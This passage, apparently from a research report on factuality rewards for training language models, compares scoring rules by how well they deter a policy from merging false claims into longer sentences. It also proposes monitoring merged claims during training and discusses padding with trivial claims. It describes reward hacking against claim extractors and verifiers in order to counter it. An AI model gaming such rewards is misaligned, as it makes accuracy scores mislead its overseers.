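The difference shows in the version of the Brandt sentence with two errors, one about Vienna and one about the year she left. The answer's nine other claims are again true and atomic.

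| Scoring rule | Split | Whole and rejected | Whole and accepted | Merging pays if *a* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary precision | 0.833 | 0.900 | 1.000 | Anything |
| Count every false part | 0.833 | 0.818 | 1.000 | Above 0.08 |
| Weight by parts, one verdict | 0.833 | 0.750 | 1.000 | Above 0.33 |
| Weight by parts, credit for true parts | 0.833 | 0.833 | 1.000 | Above 0 |

Under ordinary precision, bundling the two errors raises the score even when the verifier catches them. The other three rules remove that gain, because a rejected sentence never scores higher than the split version. None of them removes the gain when the verifier wrongly accepts a sentence, which still scores 1.000 because a reward can't penalise an error the verifier missed.

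Weighting by parts with a single verdict is the strongest deterrent in the table. Its threshold is

a* = t / (t + f),

the share of the sentence's parts that are true, however long or accurate the rest of the answer is. For the original Brandt sentence, with one error, the threshold rises from one sixth to two thirds. That is above the rough estimate of 45% for the acceptance rate. With two errors, the threshold is one third, so merging would still pay at 45%, although a verifier may well accept sentences with two errors less often.

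Giving a merged sentence credit for its true parts is fairer to the writer, but it weakens the deterrent against merging. The merged sentence scores the same as the split version if the verifier detects the errors and higher if it misses them, so merging would not lower a policy's score.

Weighting by parts also helps accurate writers who use long sentences, because twelve true facts in four unsplit sentences count as twelve supported parts instead of four claims.

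These calculations assume that something counts the parts correctly. TriQua's scoring of separate units comes closest, but Liu and colleagues tested it as a way to evaluate text, not as a training reward. Repetition can also inflate the count. From a sentence about Ronaldo winning two trophies with Corinthians, TriQua may extract two facts that each include the detail that he played for the club. That makes four units for three pieces of information, so TriQua removes the duplicate before computing the score.

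### Checking for merged claims during training

Even a good reward may develop problems as the policy's writing changes, so it makes sense to monitor the claims during training. The procedure below is a proposal. The most similar tested procedure comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who regraded their policy's answers with stronger judges every 25 training steps.

Researchers would regularly save a sample of answers with the claims that the training extractor produced. A second, stronger extractor would then try to split each claim further. This second extractor should not be used to compute the reward, or the policy could learn to exploit its weaknesses too. *CREDENCE*'s grammar check would add almost nothing to the extraction time, but it misses too many kinds of merged claim to replace the second extractor.

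The simplest figure to track is the average number of parts per claim. If the training extractor returns 1,000 claims and the second extractor divides 50 of them in two, the average is 1.05. A rise means that the policy is writing sentences the training extractor splits less well, or that the extractor is handling a new subject badly. The average doesn't measure whether the extra parts are false.

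To find that out, the verifier would check each merged claim twice, once whole and once as separate parts, using the same passages both times. The relevant cases are those where it accepts the whole claim but rejects a part. Another run with a new search for each part would show how many more errors better evidence exposes.

Some disagreement is normal, because every extra part gives the verifier another chance to reject something true. The same verifier may also return different verdicts for identical input. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček and colleagues resubmitted 293 requests unchanged and got a different verdict for 20. Researchers should therefore measure the disagreement before training starts, then look for an increase. People would need to check some of the disputed claims to find out which verdict was right.

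The sample also needs about 1,100 claims before and 1,100 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mixed claims from 2% to 4% of all claims. At 40 claims per answer, that is fewer than 30 answers each time, but claims in the same answer tend to resemble each other, so a safe sample would be several times larger. That is still a tiny fraction of the answers a training run produces.

### The price of finer claims

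Each extra claim needs its own verdict and usually its own search. On whole answers from Microsoft Copilot, checking the claims from Magomere and colleagues' trained extractor takes about 18 times as many searches and verdicts as checking those from DyDecomp.

Splitting only the merged claims requires far fewer extra verdicts than splitting everything more finely. Suppose a training step produces 512 answers with 40 claims each, which requires about 20,000 verdicts. If 5% of the claims have two parts, separating them adds about 1,000 verdicts. Switching to an extractor that returns three times as many claims adds about 40,000.

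Finer claims can also lose context. *CREDENCE* gives the example "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline." Splitting it produces one claim that the database crashed at 09:18 and another that the website went offline. The check for missing details passes because every detail is still somewhere in the list. But the claim about the website no longer has a time, so a search might find a different outage. Repeating the time in both claims would make the second one easier to check, but the sentence doesn't say exactly when the website went offline. An error in the time could also count twice.

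Splitting can also create trivial claims, which are almost always true and therefore inflate the score. Magomere and colleagues warn that FActScore's prompt produces obvious claims such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". Adding "Ada Brandt is a person", "Vienna is a place" and "1952 is a year" to the three claims from the original Brandt sentence raises the sentence's precision from two thirds to five sixths without any change to the text.

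Jiang and colleagues (2024) designed Core to counter this kind of padding. It selects informative claims that don't repeat each other, and only those count towards the score. Deleting near-duplicates, as *CREDENCE* does, wouldn't remove the padding here, because the three trivial claims about Brandt, Vienna and 1952 are all different.
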